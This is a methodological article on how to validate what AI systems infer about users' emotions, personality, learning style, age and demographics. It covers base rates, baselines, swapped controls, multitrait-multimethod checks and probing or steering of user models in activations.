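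That is good evidence that faces carry information about feelings. But a pattern across 45,231 videos can be real but too weak to identify what one person feels at one moment. *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* points out that the correlation between situations and expressions is positive but imperfect, so both sides can claim that the evidence supports them. Barrett and Cowen disagree about how much a face can reveal, but neither position supports a product that infers six emotions from the face alone.

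### From a scowl to a probability

To act on a scowl, the tutoring chatbot needs the probability that a scowling student is angry, which can be very different from the probability that an angry student scowls. Bayes' theorem connects them:

P(anger | scowl) = P(scowl | anger) × P(anger) / [P(scowl | anger) × P(anger) + P(scowl | no anger) × P(no anger)]

Barrett's figure of 25% can serve as the probability that an angry student scowls. Suppose also that students are angry in 5% of moments and scowl in 5% of the moments when they are not angry. In 2,000 moments, they would be angry in 100 and scowl in 25 of those. They would also scowl in 95 of the other 1,900, usually because they are concentrating. Only 25 of the 120 scowls (21%) would occur when students are angry.

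The system also misses 75 of the 100 angry moments, and the absence of a scowl lowers the probability of anger only from 5% to 4%. The next table shows how much the answer depends on the assumed rates, with the 25% held constant.

| Assumed share of moments when students are angry | Assumed rate of scowling when not angry | Probability that a scowling student is angry |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 57% |
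| 5% | 5% | 21% |
| 5% | 10% | 12% |
| 30% | 5% | 68% |

The last row might describe a complaints line, where a scowl would be better evidence of anger because more callers are angry to begin with. Few published studies report the rate in the middle column, so a builder would have to measure it among the product's own users by asking them how they feel at randomly chosen moments, including when the system has detected nothing.

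Checking the system against observers' judgments would hide the problem. Suppose observers call 90 of the 120 scowls angry, and the system labels all 120 as anger. The system would agree with the observers on 75% of the scowls but be right about the students' feelings on 21%.

Even the 25% depends on how researchers decided who was angry. If they insult 100 people, count all of them as angry and see 25 scowls, they will report 25%. But if the insult angered only 50 people, including everyone who scowled, the true rate is 50%. With the other two assumed rates unchanged, the probability that a scowling student is angry would rise from 21% to 34%. Weak results for facial expressions may therefore partly reflect poor criteria for deciding who felt the emotion, which is a fair point in favour of basic-emotion theory.

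### What language models infer from text

Many chatbots can infer a user's emotions only from the user's words. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests how well others can infer a writer's emotions, using 729 social media posts collected from the 123 people who wrote them. The writers marked which of 27 emotions each post expressed, or marked it as neutral. Six other people and five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then labelled the same posts.

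For each emotion, Li and colleagues compared the authors' labels with the majority vote of human readers and with that of the models. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0 to 0.45. The models did better than the human readers, mainly because they found more of the emotions that authors had marked. Averaged across emotions, the models found 50%, compared with 29% for readers of the same age group, gender and race as the author and 24% for readers who differed in at least two of these. But only 38% of the models' labels matched the author's.

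Readers and models did well when authors named their feelings or wrote "thank you". They had more trouble with posts like one whose author introduced a pet dove called Toki and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Some authors labelled posts neutral even though the wording seemed emotional. Authors labelled what they believed a post expressed, up to a year after writing it, so even their labels might not match what they felt at the time.

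In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) checked language models' inferences against the emotion words that writers had chosen for themselves. They collected over 33,000 Reddit posts containing phrases such as "I feel afraid", hid the emotion word and asked 14 models to supply it. The posts used 251 different emotion words. GPT-4o supplied the exact word 31% of the time, or 36% after seeing four similar examples.

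An exact match is a harsh standard, because "thankful" and "grateful" mean nearly the same thing. Shu and colleagues therefore also checked whether the model's word had the same profile as the reference word across eight basic emotions and positive or negative sentiment. By that measure, GPT-4o scored 39% without examples and 44% with them. The models overused words such as "anxious", "overwhelmed" and "frustrated", and tended to understate strong feelings, for example by predicting "angry" for "furious". Newer models may do better.

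The researchers then took 213 posts on which GPT-4o's word had a different profile from the writer's. Three emotion experts judged which word fitted better, without knowing which was the model's. By majority vote, they preferred the model's word 97 times and the writer's 89 times. They thought both fitted equally well in 5 cases and reached no majority in the other 22. The model was wrong all 213 times if the writers are the criterion, but it described the writers' feelings slightly better than the writers did if the experts are the criterion.

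The experts may have been right that some people choose their words carelessly, and that "overwhelmed" describes the situation better than "sad". Or the experts and the model may share an idea of what people usually feel in such situations, and so miss what was unusual about this person. The experts agreed unanimously on only 36% of the posts, so their judgement is not a firm standard either.

### Why agreement does not settle what the user felt

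Builders often check one model's emotion labels against another model's because it is cheap. If two models each choose one emotion per message and agree on a share *A* of messages, at most one can be right about each message they disagree on, so their average accuracy is at most (1 + *A*)/2. Two models that agree on 60% of messages have an average accuracy of at most 80%. If they agree on 95%, their average accuracy could be anything from 0% to 97.5%, because both can choose the same wrong emotion.

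Agreement among the models is less convincing because they learn from much of the same text and so may make related mistakes. In Li and colleagues' study, the models generally agreed with one another more than the human readers did, even though most of the labels the models applied were not ones the writers had chosen for their own texts.

Human annotators can share a model's mistakes too. Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, studied small open models using 9,870 texts whose writers had reported their own emotions. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that are easier to interpret. The features that led a model to answer "disgust" were relatively weak and were often active alongside those for anger, which tended to outweigh them. Earlier research they cite found that human annotators also often label disgust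 and anger together. If a writer felt disgusted, a model and an annotator could both answer "anger", and a test that measured their agreement would count the model's answer as correct.

A better test would ask writers what they felt, then compare the model and the annotators separately with those answers. A model that agrees with annotators but not with writers would suit the program that warns how an email sounds, but would be a poor choice for the chatbot that comforts people.

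### When users agree with what the system tells them

Asking users whether an inference is right is not enough to validate it. A user may say yes when a chatbot writes "It sounds like you're feeling overwhelmed," but agreeing with a suggestion takes less thought than describing a feeling unprompted, and people readily agree with descriptions that would fit almost anyone.

In 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test and then handed each a description supposedly based on their answers. All the students received the same description, and most thought it was accurate. Psychologists call this the Forer effect, the Barnum effect or the personal validation effect. A sentence such as "you enjoy company but sometimes need time alone" may feel personal because it is true, although it is true of nearly everyone.

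*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) tested the effect with fictitious predictions presented as the work of an AI. Participants found favourable predictions more valid, personalized, reliable and useful. A product that describes its users favourably is therefore likely to get high accuracy ratings from them, whether or not its descriptions are based on any information about them.

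The remedy is a swapped control, in which some users unknowingly see a profile that the system wrote about somebody else. Suppose users who see their own profile rate its accuracy 4.2 out of 5, and users who see somebody else's rate it 3.9. Only the difference of 0.3 is evidence that the system has learned something about individuals.

In a more sensitive version, each person sees both profiles, unlabelled, and picks the one they think is theirs. With 100 people, guessing alone would produce between 40 and 60 correct choices about 95% of the time, so 58 correct choices would be weak evidence. If 65 people choose correctly, the result is unlikely to be luck alone. But we would also expect this result if only 30 people recognised their profile and half of the other 70 guessed right.

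The two profiles must be equally flattering and about the same length, or people may choose the nicer or more detailed one. The builder should also remove facts users have told the system. A nurse will recognise a profile that mentions night shifts, even if everything it says about her personality is wrong. Swapping profiles between people of similar age and occupation makes the system less likely to pass the test for reasons unrelated to the trait.

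The same method works for a single emotion. After a session, the chatbot could ask volunteers to describe how they had felt, then show them a word. Half would see the word it inferred for them, and the rest would see one it inferred for another student working on a similar problem. If 80% accept their own word and 70% accept someone else's, most of the system's apparent 80% accuracy comes from volunteers' tendency to agree with the word they are shown. The description comes first because a suggested label can change how people see themselves, as the false learning-style labels may have done.

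Broad words like "overwhelmed" and "frustrated", which the models in *Fluent but Unfeeling* overused, probably fit many struggling students. So the builder could also show some volunteers the opposite of what the system inferred. If these volunteers accept "calm" about as often as others accept "frustrated", their agreement isn't evidence that the system can tell the two apart.

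## Judging accuracy against simple baselines: personality, learning style and age

Once a builder has chosen a criterion, they need to measure how often the system's inferences match it. That figure means little without a comparison. In the school where 400 of 1,000 students want short explanations, a chatbot that gives everyone the standard length is right for 60% of students without inferring anything. If the builder's model is right for 65%, the inference has added five percentage points.

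A baseline is a simple rule that an inference must beat. The usual baseline is to guess the most common class every time when the system sorts people into classes, and to give everyone the average score when it rates them on a scale.

### What a correlation of 0.29 means for one user

Studies of personality inference usually report correlations, which are hard to compare with any baseline. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) studied 1,000 adults who had completed a 100-item Big Five questionnaire on Facebook. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each person's 200 most recent status updates and asked the models to rate the person from 1 to 5 on each trait. The ratings had an average correlation of 0.29 with people's own scores. An earlier system trained specifically to infer personality from Facebook posts was less convenient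 but slightly more accurate, with an average correlation of 0.37.

If scores follow a bell curve and the model has to pick the more extraverted of two randomly chosen users, the chance that its pick matches the questionnaire is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation. For a correlation of 0.29 that is 59%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Users who differ a lot are easier to rank, but even when one is a standard deviation above average and the other a standard deviation below, the model ranks them correctly only 67% of the time.

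With a correlation of 0.29, the model's typical error is about 4% smaller than the error from giving everyone the average score (the fractional reduction is 1 − √(1 − *r*²)). Even this improvement assumes that the builder first rescales the model's ratings to fit the questionnaire. The raw ratings in this study were too low for conscientiousness and agreeableness and too high for neuroticism.

A weak correlation can still be useful to someone who deals with large groups. If an advertiser selected the 10% of users with the highest inferred extraversion, that group's average extraversion would be about half a standard deviation above the overall mean (0.29 × 1.755 = 0.51). The group would also include many introverts. Those errors would matter little to the advertiser, but they would matter to an introvert whose chatbot became very sociable as a result.

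### Conversations, interviews and ordinary requests

How much a model can infer depends heavily on what people are talking about. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 Americans each send 15 messages to a GPT-4 chatbot and then fill in a Big Five questionnaire. They instructed some of the chatbots to work out the user's personality without revealing it, and these chatbots' inferences had an average correlation of 0.44 with the questionnaire. The average was 0.22 when the instructions were only to get to know the user, and 0.12 when the chatbot acted as an ordinary helpful assistant.

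People rated the covert assessment about as natural and pleasant as the getting-to-know-you chat, so users may not notice when a chatbot is assessing them. But 0.12 is the most relevant figure for products that infer personality from everyday requests for help. Fifteen messages is a short sample, and a real account may contain thousands. More text might improve accuracy, although most of the correlations for the Facebook data were close to their maximum well before the models had processed all 200 posts.

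Later studies have not shown steady progress. In the interviews that Zhu and colleagues analysed in 2025, no trait had a correlation above 0.25. In *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) tried other methods on what appear to be the same 518 people's interviews. They asked GPT-4.1 Mini to reason step by step, fine-tuned two smaller models, and trained simple statistical models on embeddings of the transcripts, but every correlation stayed below 0.26. Better prompting alone therefore seems unlikely to make these inferences accurate, even allowing for the unreliability of the ten-item questionnaire.

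Chatbots designed to assess personality are still the most accurate. In a 2026 study by Matšenas and colleagues, 33 people talked to one, and the correlations averaged 0.46 across the five traits, with extraversion the highest and agreeableness the lowest. But the questions may not need to be about personality. *The Effect of Prompt Construct Relevance* (Li, 2026) scored the personalities of 133 people from chatbot conversations about what kinds of work interested them. The scores were about as valid as those from prompts written to reveal personality. This fits the earlier results if accuracy depends on whether people talk about themselves, which they do when describing work they would enjoy but mostly don't when asking for help with a spreadsheet.

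| What the model read | Average correlation | Two random users ranked correctly | Reduction in error from guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with an ordinary assistant | 0.12 | 54% | 1% |
| Getting-to-know-you chat | 0.22 | 57% | 2% |
| Interviews (best trait only) | 0.25 | 58% | 3% |
| Facebook posts | 0.29 | 59% | 4% |
| Covert personality assessment, 2024 | 0.44 | 65% | 10% |
| Personality assessment, 2026 (33 people) | 0.46 | 65% | 11% |

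Friends of 68 participants in the Facebook study also rated the participants' personalities, using a ten-item questionnaire. The friends' ratings had an average correlation of 0.30 with the participants' self-ratings, so Peters and Matz concluded that the models were on a par with human observers. With 68 people, a correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true value from about 0.07 to 0.50, so the friends could have been much more or much less accurate than the models.

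### Larger errors for some groups

An average can also hide differences between groups. Peters and Matz report that the models' inferences seemed more accurate for women and for younger people. The models' errors were smaller for women on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, although GPT-4's were larger for women on extraversion. Yet the models ranked people about as well among men as among women.

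Both results can be true because a model can rank people correctly and still score them all too low. In this study, women described themselves as slightly more agreeable than men did, and the models greatly exaggerated the gap. If a model scores every man half a point too low on agreeableness, the correlation among men doesn't change, so the error doesn't affect a researcher who only compares men with each other. But a chatbot that treats everyone who scores below 3 as disagreeable will misjudge many more men than women. An auditor should check both the correlation and the average error within each group.

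The evidence on age is weaker. GPT-3.5 made larger errors for older users on openness and conscientiousness but smaller ones on agreeableness, and GPT-4's errors did not differ by age. The average user was 24, and "older" meant the older half of the sample, so the study provides little evidence about people in their sixties. The later experiment with chatbots found few differences by age, gender, race, education or income, but Peters and colleagues call that finding preliminary because the groups were small.

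### Seventy per cent accuracy and eleven intuitive learners

Accuracy is easier to understand than a correlation, but it can be more misleading when one class is much more common than the other. *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student-AI Dialogues* (Zamanifard, Goudarzi and Robb, 2026) tested whether language models can infer learning styles from conversation. In the study, 270 undergraduates filled in the questionnaire for the Felder-Silverman model and then worked through an open-ended problem with a chatbot. The researchers kept 153 of them, dropping those with incomplete records, fewer than ten meaningful messages, or superficial or off-task conversations.

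GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash read each conversation and classified the student on three dimensions. One was sensing versus intuitive, roughly a preference for concrete facts or for abstract ideas. GPT-4o classified 70% of the students correctly on it. But 114 of the 153 students were sensing learners, so always answering "sensing" would have been correct for 74.5% of them.

| Questionnaire result | GPT-4o answered "sensing" | GPT-4o answered "intuitive" | Recall |
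|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing (114 students) | 96 | 18 | 84.2% |
| Intuitive (39 students) | 28 | 11 | 28.2% |

Recall is the share of a class that the model identifies correctly. GPT-4o identified 84.2% of the sensing learners but only 11 of the 39 intuitive ones (28.2%). Balanced accuracy is the average of the two recalls, here 56%, so both classes count equally regardless of their size. Always answering "sensing" would give recalls of 100% and 0%, and so a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

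GPT-4o's answers may still contain a little information. It called 29 students intuitive and was right about 11 of them, or 38%, while only 25.5% of all the students were intuitive. A tutor that acted on the label would be wrong about the other 18. With a sample this small, answers unrelated to the students' styles would also produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about one time in ten.

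Researchers often report a weighted F1 score, which can hide the same problem as accuracy even though it looks more rigorous. F1 combines a class's recall with its precision, the share of the model's labels for that class that are correct. The weighted version averages the F1 scores of all classes in proportion to class size. GPT-4o scored 68%, but always answering "sensing" would score about 64%, because "sensing" is the large class and counts for most of the average.

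The researchers then gave each model 60 labelled conversations as examples before it classified new students. In the table, the figure before each arrow is the result without examples, and the figure after it is the result with them. The baseline always guesses the more common class, which is listed first in each pair.

| Dimension and baseline | Model | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Commoner class found | Rarer class found |
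|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing / intuitive, 74.5% | GPT-4o | 70% → 73% | 56% → 49% | 96 → 112 of 114 | 11 → 0 of 39 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73% → 73% | 53% → 52% | 107 → 108 of 114 | 5 → 4 of 39 |
| Sequential / global, 64.1% | GPT-4o | 67% → 57% | 58% → 46% | 90 → 83 of 98 | 13 → 4 of 55 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64% → 61% | 52% → 53% | 92 → 82 of 98 | 6 → 12 of 55 |
| Active / reflective, 52.3% | GPT-4o | 58% → 56% | 59% → 55% | 23 → 55 of 80 | 65 → 30 of 73 |
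| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53% → 54% | 51% → 52% | 78 → 73 of 80 | 3 → 9 of 73 |

In the first row, the examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy by three points, but the number of intuitive learners it found fell from 11 to none. A builder who looked only at accuracy would have counted this as an improvement.

Without examples, GPT-4o classified 122 of the 153 students as reflective rather than active, while Gemini classified 148 as active. Both models read the same conversations, but they could have agreed on at most 36 students, so switching from one to the other would have reversed most students' labels. Neither model's accuracy was far above the baseline.

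Newer models may do better, but many of the 117 students the team excluded, such as those who wrote little, would probably have been harder to classify. The team also didn't test a conventional text classifier trained on the same conversations, which might have been a harder baseline to beat.

Even perfect agreement would only reproduce the questionnaire's labels, some of which would flip if the student changed one answer. The questionnaire has eleven questions for each dimension, so a student who answers six one way and five the other gets the same label as one who answers all eleven the same way.

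### Age from complete ChatGPT histories

For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age and gender. They removed messages in which users revealed such details about themselves, then asked Llama 3.3, an open model, to infer each person's age bracket from the remaining messages.

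| Age | People | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 389 | 69% |
| 25–34 | 424 | 51% |
| 35–44 | 185 | 35% |
| 45 and over | 59 | 0% |

Overall, the model classified 52% of people correctly, compared with 40% for always guessing 25–34. Its balanced accuracy was 39%, compared with 25% for any constant guess among four classes. That is a real improvement, but most of it doesn't require a language model, because XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, had a weighted F1 of 0.48 for age, compared with 0.51 for the language model.

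The model did not identify anyone aged 45 or over. Its written explanations show that it tended to treat contemporary interests as a sign of youth, and it put people over 45 who discussed 3D modelling software in younger brackets. It was more accurate about gender, getting about 76% right against a baseline of 66%, but it identified 89% of the men and only half of the women. It often took technical questions as a sign that the user was a man, so the overall 76% is a poor guide to whether it will be right about a woman who writes software.

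### ChatGPT's age prediction

OpenAI's system has the simpler task of telling under-18s from adults. At the launch in January 2026, OpenAI said the system took account of the account's age, the hours when the user was active and the age the user had stated. The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, now also lists the general topics people discuss among the signals.

The prediction has had larger consequences since August 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that anyone the system estimates to be under 18 is automatically moved to a version with more safeguards and study features, which limits violent and sexual role-play, for example. OpenAI also uses this version when the system isn't confident. The account holder gets an email and a prompt to verify their age with a selfie, an identity document or both. Once an adult has done so, OpenAI lifts the restrictions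 and stops predicting that user's age.

The help page says only that age prediction "is not perfect". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the system had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults, which is the best-known figure for its errors. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so a 12% error rate would mean about 12 million minors classed as adults.

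A newer test is less reassuring but does not provide an updated rate. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days. No account switched to the teenage version, even when the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. Because these were test accounts, their other signals may not have looked like a real teenager's, but a user's statement that they are 13 is about the strongest evidence of age that a conversation can contain.

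Age detection can also mistake adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who ended up with the teenage restrictions and were unhappy about giving up privacy to remove them. These complaints show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

### How many flagged accounts belong to adults

The 12% figure covers only minors. As with the scowls, working out how often a flag is right also requires the share of accounts that belong to minors and the share of adults the system flags by mistake. The Youth AI Safety Institute puts ChatGPT's weekly users at over a billion, so 100 million minors would be about 10% of them. The share of adults flagged by mistake is unknown, but this example assumes it is 5%.

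Out of 1,000 accounts, 100 would belong to minors, and the system would flag 88 of them. It would also flag 45 of the 900 adults. So 45 of the 133 flagged accounts, or 34%, would belong to adults, even though the system would classify 88% of minors and 95% of adults correctly.

The system's overall accuracy would be 94.3%, since it would classify 88 minors and 855 adults correctly. Calling everyone an adult would be 90% accurate but would identify no minors. The four-point gap makes the system look barely worthwhile, but its balanced accuracy is 91.5%, compared with 50% for calling everyone an adult. Accuracy understates the system's value because the larger class dominates the figure, which is also why accuracy made GPT-4o look better than it was on learning styles.

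The next table gives the share of flagged accounts that belong to adults when the 88% stays the same and the other two figures change.

| Share of accounts that belong to minors | 1% of adults flagged | 5% of adults flagged | 10% of adults flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, perhaps an office tool | 27% | 65% | 79% |
| 10%, as in the ChatGPT example | 9% | 34% | 51% |
| 30%, perhaps a homework app | 3% | 12% | 21% |

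A company could therefore quote the same error rates when selling an age predictor to an office-software firm and a homework app, even if most of the office tool's flags were wrong.

Whether one mistake in three is acceptable depends on how much harm the mistakes do. An adult wrongly placed in the teenage version can still use ChatGPT and can correct the error with a selfie or an identity document. A minor misclassified as an adult may see material that OpenAI thinks unsuitable, and probably won't ask for restrictions. Wrongly flagging several adults for each additional minor the system catches is therefore reasonable, provided that adults can correct the error quickly. The case for doing so would be much weaker if a flag closed the account.

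OpenAI learns that it has wrongly classed an adult as a minor when that person verifies their age, but not when they accept the restrictions or leave. This correction route doesn't reveal minors wrongly classed as adults. To estimate how many there are, OpenAI would have to check the ages of a random sample of accounts classed as adult. Testing only on teenagers who gave their real age at sign-up could overstate the system's accuracy, because those who lie about their age may also use ChatGPT differently.

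## Checking that the score tracks the trait and not something correlated with it

A score can beat a simple baseline and still measure the wrong thing. The tutoring chatbot's score for "wants short explanations" might mostly reflect how tired students are. If tired students also tend to choose short explanations, the score would predict choices better than guessing, but it would be wrong about alert students who like them. To detect this, the builder has to compare the score with measures of other traits as well as with other measures of the same trait.

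### Two traits measured in two ways

Different measures of the same trait should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should agree less (discriminant validity). In 1959, Campbell and Fiske proposed checking both with a multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations among scores for at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods.

Suppose the chatbot's language model reads a term's transcripts and scores each student on how much they want short explanations and how tired they usually are in sessions. The students also answer a questionnaire about both. The correlations below are invented, and the figures in brackets are reliabilities.

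| | Transcript: short | Transcript: tired | Questionnaire: short | Questionnaire: tired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript: short | (0.68) | | | |
| Transcript: tired | 0.55 | (0.68) | | |
| Questionnaire: short | 0.32 | 0.06 | (0.80) | |
| Questionnaire: tired | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.29 | (0.80) |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the method to assessments of factory work, sets out Campbell and Fiske's criteria. Two measures of the same trait should correlate substantially, and here they correlate at 0.32 for both traits. That correlation should be higher than the one between different traits measured by different methods (0.06), and it is. It should also be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method. The transcript scores fail this test badly, because they correlate with each other at 0.55.

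Terse typing could explain the failure. Suppose the model treats short messages as a sign of both traits, so that each transcript score loads 0.72 on terseness and only 0.40 on its own trait. If the traits correlate at 0.20, they contribute 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.03 to the correlation between the two scores. Terseness contributes the other 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.52.

A builder with only the transcripts might conclude from the 0.55 that tired students want short explanations. If the model also scored boredom and shyness from the same transcripts, terse typing could make all four scores correlate, and the builder might mistake the terse typing for a trait such as "disengagement".

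A second language model reading the same transcripts could make the same mistake, so the second method needs different evidence, such as a questionnaire or the student's choices between long and short versions.

Even two very different methods can agree for the wrong reason. Suppose younger students write less and also tend to say that they want short explanations, so that being younger correlates at 0.60 with the transcript score and at 0.50 with the questionnaire answer. Age alone would then produce a correlation of 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 between the two measures, which is nearly all of the 0.32. Among students of the same age, the correlation would be about 0.03:

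(0.32 − 0.30) / √((1 − 0.60²) × (1 − 0.50²)) = 0.03

In that case the school could give the chatbot each student's age. The matrix would not have revealed the problem, because it includes only the traits the builder thought to measure.

### What published matrices show

Measures of the same trait can agree closely without distinguishing it from other traits. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's criteria to language models playing users with assigned personalities. It measured six facets of personality by three methods. Measures of the same facet had an average correlation of 0.73, and the correlation was clearly above zero in 99% of 360 tests. But it exceeded the correlations between different facets measured by different methods in only 79% of the tests, and those between different facets measured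 by the same method in 71%. All three criteria were met in 68%. The weakest facets were creative imagination and intellectual curiosity, which are easy to confuse.

Low correlations between different traits are evidence of discriminant validity only if each score also agrees with another measure of the same trait. In the Reddit study, two methods of scoring the same trait had an average correlation of only 0.06. Harry and colleagues point out that the correlations between different traits were similarly low, so neither method seemed to confuse one trait with another, but two lists of random numbers would produce the same pattern.

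*EviDial* (2026) used five procedures to judge whether conversations contained enough evidence to assess each of nine symptoms of depression. The average correlation was 0.74 between different procedures' judgements of the same symptom, and 0.31 between the same procedure's judgements of different symptoms. After the researchers subtracted each participant's average, these correlations fell to 0.62 and −0.07. Much of the original correlation between symptoms therefore seems to arise because some people's conversations contained more evidence about the symptoms in general.

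The tutoring chatbot's builder could use the same correction, subtracting each student's average from their scores, to remove the effect of terseness, but only with many scores per student. The subtraction always lowers the correlations between scores. With just two scores, it makes one the exact negative of the other, whatever they measure.

### A dashboard of the user's attributes

The scores discussed so far come from what a language model writes about a user. Researchers have also looked for models of the user in the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a conversation. They train a probe, usually a weighted sum of the activations, to predict something about the user.

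Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes on Llama-2-Chat to infer a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The probes were right 94–98% of the time on test conversations. The team then built TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows these attributes beside the chat and lets the user change them. When 19 people tried it, the inferred attributes were right 78% of the time after six turns, and less often for women.

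The high test accuracy depends on unusual data. Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with a given attribute, and a model told to play a teenager will make the age obvious. To check how much of the accuracy this could explain, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained ordinary classifiers on the same conversations, using only counts of words, word pairs and short strings of characters.

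| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest class | Word and character counts | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% |

The counts do about as well as the probes, using only the user's messages. Some of the cues may be specific to the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained the counts on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested them on Llama's, their accuracy on socioeconomic status was 90%, compared with 97% when both sets came from Llama. Accuracy on gender was almost the same either way (76% and 77%), so Llama's conversations seem to have revealed less about gender.

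### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Garg proposes judging every probe against a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well simple features of the input, such as word counts, predict the attribute. The ceiling is how well the best possible predictor could do with the whole input. A probe has to score in the gap between them, called the headroom, to show that the model has computed something the simple features don't provide.

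share of headroom recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For gender, the floor is 0.92 and the probe scores 0.94. Nobody knows the true ceiling, so Garg sets it to 1, the highest possible value. The probe then recovers (0.94 − 0.92)/(1 − 0.92) = 25% of the headroom. That figure is very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the floor runs from 0.89 to 0.94, which corresponds to shares from 45% down to zero.

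A probe can't show anything about the model's inferences when there is no headroom between the floor and the ceiling. This happens if every student who wants short explanations asks for them outright, because word counts will then find them all. It also happens if the transcripts contain no sign of what students want, because no method can then score above the floor. The probe would score very well in the first case and badly in the second.

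The ceiling also helps explain why a score drops on new data. In one of Garg's experiments, small networks had to estimate a hidden quantity from noisy examples. On noisier data, the share of variation that a probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered about the same share of the headroom as before (78%, then 82%), so the lower score doesn't suggest that the networks had got worse.

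Garg argues that because the role-played conversations in Chen and colleagues' study reveal the user's attributes by design, high accuracy on them cannot show whether Llama has a user model.

A better test would use data where the wording doesn't reveal the answer. In an example Garg gives from research on whether models represent truth, probes trained on statements comparing numbers were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. A classifier trained on word counts from the same number statements was at chance (49%), because nothing about the wording carried over. For a user attribute such as age, researchers could train a probe on real people's conversations about cooking and test it on other people's conversations about tax, using self-reported ages as labels.

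### What steering adds

A successful probe shows that an attribute can be read from a model's activations, but the model might never use it. To test whether it does, researchers can add a pattern linked to an attribute such as "low income" to the activations and see whether the model's answers change. TalkTuner steers the model this way when a user changes an attribute on its dashboard.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, looked for a pattern that works for both reading and steering. They gave three open models real conversations and adversarial prompts, then asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user and called its answers "beliefs". They compressed the activations from each conversation into 128 numbers, added these to a copy of the model that had not seen the conversation, and adjusted the compression until the copy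 gave the same answers about the user as the original.

Steering Llama 3.1 through these 128 numbers changed its answer about the chosen attribute to the intended one 78% of the time, compared with 21% for steering through the ordinary activations and 13% for adding a random pattern. This is good evidence that the 128 numbers affect the model's answers.

The steering result is weaker evidence that the model represents each attribute separately. On average, the same steering also changed 37% of the answers about the other 12 attributes. This is the discriminant validity problem again. If a user sets "income" to low on a dashboard and gets cheaper holiday suggestions, a change in what the model infers about education or age might be partly responsible.

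Some attributes were almost impossible to separate. The directions for benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of AI errors and a friendly style had an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical. If a dashboard gave each of these attributes its own slider, all four sliders would do nearly the same thing.

The experiment also supports Garg's concern about artificial data. Holmov and colleagues trained other probes on prompts that began with an explicit cue about the user. For Llama, these probes had an F1 score, averaged equally over classes, of 0.99 on similar prompts but only 0.43 on natural conversations, where probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70. The scores on natural conversations measure agreement with the model's own answers about the user, so a probe with a perfect score could still reproduce a wrong inference.

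### Inference from stereotypes

A role-playing model may convey that a user is a woman by having her ask about clothes. A probe trained on such conversations could learn to detect an interest in clothes instead of gender and still score well. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, separated users' stated groups from stereotypes about those groups. They built 14,000 conversations from templates in which the user either states a group or doesn't. The user then asks about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits that are either neutral or stereotypical of some group. They trained their probes only on the introductions, so the probes could not learn the stereotypes.

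The three small open models tested all inferred users' groups from stereotypical topics. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, with no mention of race, the probe classified Gemma's user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

Stating an identity reduced this problem but did not always prevent it. When white users discussed topics stereotypically associated with another group, Gemma's probe favoured that group over the one they had stated. Llama's probe was affected mostly by gender stereotypes and gave the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

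Asking the models directly would not have revealed the problem. When users who had not stated a group asked "What is my race?" or a similar question, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of conversations. But when a user who had discussed stereotypically Asian topics asked Llama for a story about a festival from "my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. An auditor should therefore include requests for which a good answer depends on the user's background.

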